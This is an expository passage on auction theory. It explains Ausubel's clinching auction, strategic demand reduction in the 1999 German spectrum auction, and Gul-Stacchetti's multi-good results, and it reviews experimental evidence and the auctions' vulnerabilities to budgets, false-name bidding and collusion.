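A's plan depends on what it expects D to do. If D were about to leave at 76, A should wait and buy all three licences at that price. Ausubel shows that if there is a small chance that A's third licence is worth some other amount near 85, A can deduce what D will do. D should keep asking for one licence until the price reaches 85, because A might cut its demand at any moment and leave one for D. Knowing this, A does best to end the auction at 75. Iterated elimination leaves only this outcome, so reasoning about rivals leads to a price of 75, whereas price-taking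 leads to 85.

Firms have ended real auctions this way. In October 1999, Germany offered ten almost identical blocks of spectrum to its four mobile phone companies. In the first round, Mannesmann bid 36.36 million marks per megahertz on five of them and 40 million on the other five. The minimum raise was 10%, so the lowest new bid allowed on the cheaper five was almost exactly 40 million. T-Mobil bid 40.01 million on those five in the second round, and nobody bid again. The two largest firms had split the spectrum at what Ausubel considers an uncompetitively low price. The firms named their own prices, so this was not strictly a clock auction, but bidding tends to equalise the prices of similar licences, which gives firms the same reason to hold back.

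*Dynamics of multidimensional Simple Clock Auctions* (2025) analyses a format that many spectrum sales used in the 2010s, with a separate clock for each kind of licence. If a bidder's rivals honestly state what they want at each price, and a higher price for one kind never lowers their demand for another, the bidder does best by asking for the same bundle from start to finish. The buyer in the Tokyo section who pledged 4 units at every price followed the same strategy.

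### Securing a licence when rivals give it up

Ausubel keeps the rising clock but changes the payment. At each price, the auctioneer adds up what a bidder's rivals want. If the total is less than the supply, the bidder is certain to win the difference, because rivals may not raise their demand later. The bidder buys those units at once at the current price, and Ausubel calls them "clinched". The table shows how the five licences are sold when bids are honest.

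| Price | What has changed | Demand of A, B, C, D, E | Total demand | Licences clinched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Auction opens | 3, 1, 3, 2, 2 | 11 | none |
| 49 | E has left, C cuts to two | 3, 1, 2, 2, 0 | 8 | none |
| 65 | D cuts to one | 3, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 7 | A's first |
| 75 | B leaves | 3, 0, 2, 1, 0 | 6 | A's second, C's first |
| 85 | D leaves | 3, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 5 | A's third, C's second |

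At 65, for example, A's rivals want only four of the five licences, so A clinches one. A pays 65 + 75 + 85 = 225, and C pays 75 + 85 = 160. The firms that value the licences most get them, and the seller receives 385, which is 10 more than when A cuts its demand and everyone pays 75 per licence.

A no longer has a reason to cut its demand. If it dropped to two licences when the price reached 75, it would pay 140 and gain 96. If it bids honestly, it gains 114, which is 18 more, because the third licence is worth 103 and adds only 85 to what it pays. Its rivals' bids set the price of each licence, so A's own bids affect only how many it wins.

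The payments are the same as in a sealed-bid auction that William Vickrey proposed in 1961, where winners pay the highest bids that their purchases displace. The clock has the practical advantage that winners never reveal how much more they would have paid. In a sealed auction, a government might learn that a firm paid $100 million for a licence it valued at $1 billion. Newspapers would call the sale a giveaway, and a dishonest auctioneer could insert a false bid just below the winner's to raise the price.

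### What bidders see and what they can deduce

Ausubel's results assume that bidders know what the units are worth to them, whatever others think, and that each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. The results also depend on what bidders learn during the auction.

| What bidders learn as the price rises | Is honesty weakly dominant? | Is honesty by everyone an equilibrium? | Is honesty the only outcome of iterated elimination? |
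|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the auction is still open | Yes | Yes | Yes, if values are uncertain |
| Total demand | No | Yes | Yes, if values are uncertain |
| Every rival's demand | No | Yes | Yes, if values are uncertain |

When bidders see only the price, they can't react to one another. Bidding honestly is then weakly dominant, as submitting an honest schedule was in Goeree and Lindsay's market, so bidders don't need to form beliefs about their rivals.

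When bidders can see demand during the auction, honest bidding can be a mistake against an odd rival. Suppose two units are for sale, and one bidder values the first at 10 and the second at 8. A rival keeps asking for both units but will leave as soon as this bidder cuts to one. If the bidder is honest, she cuts to one unit at a price of 8, gets it at 9 and gains 1. If she cuts at a price of 1, she gets the unit at 2 and gains 8. Honest bidding is still the best reply to honest rivals, whatever their values and whatever has happened so far in the auction. Economists call honest bidding by everyone an ex post perfect equilibrium for this reason.

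Other equilibria exist. Suppose two units are for sale, and a first and second unit are worth 4 and 2 to one bidder and 3 and 1 to another. If both bid honestly, each wins one unit, and the first bidder pays 1 and the second pays 2. But both could ask for only one unit from the start and pay nothing. Neither would gain by asking for a second unit, because the other would keep asking for one until the price exceeded what the second unit was worth to the bidder seeking it.

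Uncertainty about values rules out this arrangement. Ausubel assumes that each bidder thinks a rival's values could be anything up to some maximum. Iterated elimination then removes weakly dominated strategies, meaning those for which some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. In the two-unit example, this takes three rounds:

- Nobody gives up a last unit while it is worth more than the price.
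- Once the rival has cut to one unit, nobody drops a second unit too early. The rival will now hold on until the price reaches its value, and it might turn out to value the unit very little.
- By the same reasoning, nobody drops a second unit too early even before the rival has cut.

The published auction had a flaw in its rationing rule, which decides who gets the leftover units when several bidders reduce their demands at once and total demand falls below supply. In a comment with the same title, Okamoto (2018) gave a counterexample to the equilibrium result and changed the auction to restore it. Ausubel (2018) accepts the correction in his reply and notes that such details can determine whether bidders do best by bidding honestly in auctions of this kind. He also discusses processing bids one after another as a way to restore honest bidding.

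Later designs build on the same results. *The Tiered Clinching Auction with Applications to Carbon Offset Markets* (2026) reaches all three conclusions in the table for a new version of the auction. *Demand reduction and initial endowments in consignment auctions* (2026) considers bidders who already hold some units of the good. In its rising-price auction, each bidder's dominant strategy is to stay in until the price reaches their value. The result is the same as in a Nash equilibrium that bidders could otherwise reach only by knowing each other's values.

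### Where tatonnement and deduction give the same answer

The general proof starts at the highest possible price and works downward. At that price no later bidding remains, so nobody can gain by influencing rivals, and any dishonest bid is weakly dominated. One step lower, every bidder knows that rivals will bid honestly at the next price whatever happens now, so a dishonest bid gains nothing there either. The same argument applies at each lower price, down to the opening one. Only the bids a price taker would make remain, so bidders who reason fully about their rivals bid the same way as bidders who never think about them.

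This agreement is closer than in the farmers' markets, where deduction reached the market-clearing price only if supply responded less strongly than demand. Here the slopes of the curves don't matter. The bidders need to know only that their rivals are rational and that any values are possible, while the farmers also had to know the demand and supply curves. If the bidders know more, the seller can even be worse off, because deduction doesn't rule out the arrangement in which both bidders pay nothing when their values are common knowledge.

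The final price is the competitive one, but winners pay less for the units they clinch early. The argument depends on eliminating weakly dominated strategies, which is a stronger step than discarding actions that are never a best reply and requires bidders to take every possibility seriously, however unlikely. The order of such eliminations can sometimes change the result, but Ausubel proves that it does not in this auction.

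The biggest difficulty is the length of the reasoning. If the licence price rises in steps of $1 million past the highest value of 125, the proof uses more than a hundred rounds of reasoning. If the price rises continuously, Ausubel's argument needs one round for each level of total demand above the supply. Five firms that can each ask for three licences want at most 15, which is ten more than the supply, so ten rounds are enough. Players of the guessing game rarely went beyond two. If the auctioneer hides demand, one round is enough, so withholding information is the easier way to make honest bidding the obvious choice.

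### Goods of different kinds

Gul and Stacchetti (2000), in *The English Auction with Differentiated Commodities*, designed a rising-price auction for several kinds of indivisible goods that are substitutes. All prices start at zero, and the auction raises only the prices of goods in excess demand. If bidders report their demands honestly, it reaches the lowest prices at which all markets clear, much as the market makers for butter and margarine did.

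In one example, a first bidder values item a at 8, item b at 9 and the pair at 12. A second bidder values them at 6, 8 and 14. If both bid honestly, the prices of a and b rise to 6 and 7, the first bidder gets a, and the second gets b and gains 1. But if the second bidder pretended to want only b, the first would stop competing for b when its price reached 4, and the second would gain 4. The Vickrey payment for b is also 4, because the first bidder gets only a, worth 8, instead of the pair, worth 12.

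Gul and Stacchetti prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if the lowest clearing prices always equal the Vickrey payments. They are equal when each bidder wants only one item, or when the market contains enough copies of every bidder and good. But if there are at least three bidders and four goods, no auction whose prices only rise can always produce the Vickrey result. In their proof, one bidder's payment depends on information the auctioneer can get only while one good costs less than 3 and another costs more than 3. A second bidder's payment depends on information available only when the first good costs more than 3 and the second costs less. To get both, the auctioneer would have to lower one of the prices.

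Ausubel (2006), in *An Efficient Dynamic Auction for Heterogeneous Commodities*, avoids the obstacle by using several price paths. The basic procedure is an ordinary tatonnement, in which prices can rise or fall with excess demand. When rivals' demand for a good falls, the auctioneer credits units to a bidder at the current price. When rivals' demand rises, the auctioneer takes units back and refunds the current price. In Ausubel's example, three bidders compete for 10 units of good A and 8 units of good B. The table shows the first bidder's account.

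| Prices of A and B | Rivals want | What happens to the bidder's account | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 10 and 8 | nothing yet | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 and 7 | gains one A and one B | 9 |
| 5 and 7 | 8 and 5 | gains one A and two B | 28 |
| 6 and 7 | 7 and 6 | gains one A and gives back one B | 27 |
| 7 and 8 | 6 and 6 | gains one A | 34 |

The bidder ends up with four units of A and two of B for 34, although they would cost 44 at the final prices.

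Bidding honestly is in a bidder's interest because, if the rivals are honest, these credits and refunds add up to the value that the rivals lose as prices move from start to finish, whichever route the prices take. The bidder's gain is therefore the combined value of the final allocation to everyone, minus an amount the bidder can't influence. The bidder wants the allocation with the highest combined value, and honest bidding leads to it. With divisible goods, this works even if the goods are complements, provided that extra units are worth less and less. Prices can't circle as they do in Scarf's economy, because Ausubel assumes that price changes don't affect demand by making bidders richer or poorer.

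The opening prices also affect how much each bidder owes. In the example, any two bidders together want exactly 10 units of A and 8 of B at the opening prices, so each bidder pays exactly the Vickrey amount. When bidders differ, no single set of opening prices does this for everyone. Ausubel therefore has the auctioneer first find, for each bidder, the prices that would clear the market without that bidder. The auctioneer then continues from one of these points to the prices that clear the whole market. With three bidders, this takes four price paths, which are used to calculate everyone's payment.

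Ausubel accepts Gul and Stacchetti's theorem but objects to their restriction to a single rising price path, since Walras's prices could move both ways. He also offers an answer to Arrow's question of who sets the price when everyone takes it as given. In this auction, bidders know that they affect the price but still do best by acting as if they did not. The result is weaker than the one for identical units because Ausubel proves that honest bidding is a best reply to honest rivals at every stage, but not that iterated elimination rules out all other strategies.

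Other designers have worked on related problems:

- Ausubel and Milgrom (2001), in *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, let bidders make offers for whole bundles, and find that straightforward bidding is an equilibrium when the goods are substitutes.
- Yokote (2020) looks for the loosest limits on withdrawing bids that still keep honest bidding an equilibrium, first when each bidder wants one item and then in Ausubel's setting.
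- Shioura and Yang (2015), in *Equilibrium, Auction, and Generalized Gross Substitutes and Complements*, handle two groups of goods that complement each other, such as tables and chairs, by raising the prices of one group while lowering those of the other. Prices converge from any starting point if bidders report honestly, but every bidder pays the same price per unit, so the reason to hold back remains.

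### Whether people bid honestly

Ausubel's 2004 article summarises the early experiments with clinching. John Kagel and Dan Levin (2001) had people bid against computers for two units, and the auctions achieved more than 99% of the predicted gains from trade. Kagel and colleagues (2003) found that people made bids that were much closer to honest in this auction than in Vickrey's sealed-bid version. Dirk Engelmann and Veronika Grimm (2003) obtained similar results when all the bidders were people.

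Bidders were more honest in the clock auction than in the sealed auction, the opposite of what the theory alone would suggest. Honesty is weakly dominant in the sealed auction, but justifying it in the clock auction may take many rounds of elimination. Kagel and colleagues infer that a simple, transparent procedure may matter more to ordinary people than a strong theoretical guarantee. The bidders probably did not reason through the rounds of elimination. They only had to decide, at each price, whether another unit was worth it, much as the uninformed traders in Pouget's tatonnement answered one price at a time.

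The payment rule seems to matter too. In Joyce's 1998 experiment, people who faced a computer programmed to bid honestly in an ordinary tatonnement systematically held back. Kagel and Levin's participants also faced computers, but the payment rule gave them no reason to hold back, and the outcome almost exactly matched the prediction for honest bidders. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

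Alejandro Manelli and colleagues (2000) got a less favourable result when they auctioned three units whose value to each bidder depended partly on what the others knew. The clock auction raised more revenue than the sealed-bid auction but allocated the units less efficiently. Many participants bid for all three units after learning that a third unit was worth nothing to them.

### Budgets, shared information and collusion

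A limited budget can prevent a firm from bidding honestly. Suppose firm A in the licence example can spend at most $240 million. In a sealed auction, it could not afford to declare that all three licences are worth more than $85 million each, since that could commit it to paying $255 million. In the clock auction, it needs only $225 million to win all three. But the clock auction does not always have this advantage, because firms may bid for units they don't want in order to use up a rival's budget.

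The problem is harder when bidders' information bears on one another's values, as when oil companies have different surveys of the same field. Suppose that three units are for sale, each bidder wants up to two, and the most optimistic bidder gets two while the next gets one. Winning two units then suggests a lower value than winning one, because it means that everybody else was less optimistic. Sealed bids can't account for this without giving units to the wrong people. Ausubel shows that a clock auction can be efficient here if the price returns to zero whenever a bidder leaves.

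This remedy is easy to abuse. A bidder could register under their real name and two false ones, and keep all three bidding until the rivals leave. The first false bidder then drops out, which resets the price to zero. The second drops out right after, and the real bidder clinches nearly everything for almost nothing. If the price never goes back down and bidders' values are independent of what others know, false names bring no benefit.

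The reset also works only if each bidder values every unit equally, up to a known limit. Otherwise, the quantity a bidder asks for at the start reveals how much he or she knows. The bidder then has a reason to ask for less, so that rivals become less optimistic and leave sooner. The insider in Medrano and Vives's model of the Paris opening has a similar motive to hide information.

Clinching does not rule out collusion either. Two firms that know each other's business may be nearly certain of each other's values, and could share the units from the start, as in the two-unit example where both pay nothing. Ausubel's elimination argument requires only a small chance that a rival's values differ from those expected, but when that chance is tiny, the expected loss from cooperating is tiny too.

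The version for several goods is also complicated. Critics object that it requires too much communication and that, on some price paths, bidders must report information that barely affects their own payments. Ausubel acknowledges the criticism and argues that simple designs are more likely to work in practice, even if they fall short of the theoretical ideal.

In *Procurement Auctions with Best and Final Offers* (2025), a buyer lowers the price offered to each seller, and a seller can freeze its own price at any point. Unlike in traditional falling-price auctions, honesty is not a dominant strategy. But the result is efficient in every subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each seller's plan is a best reply to the others' plans at every stage. Sellers therefore have to anticipate one another's moves, which bidders in Ausubel's auction don't need to do when they see only the price.
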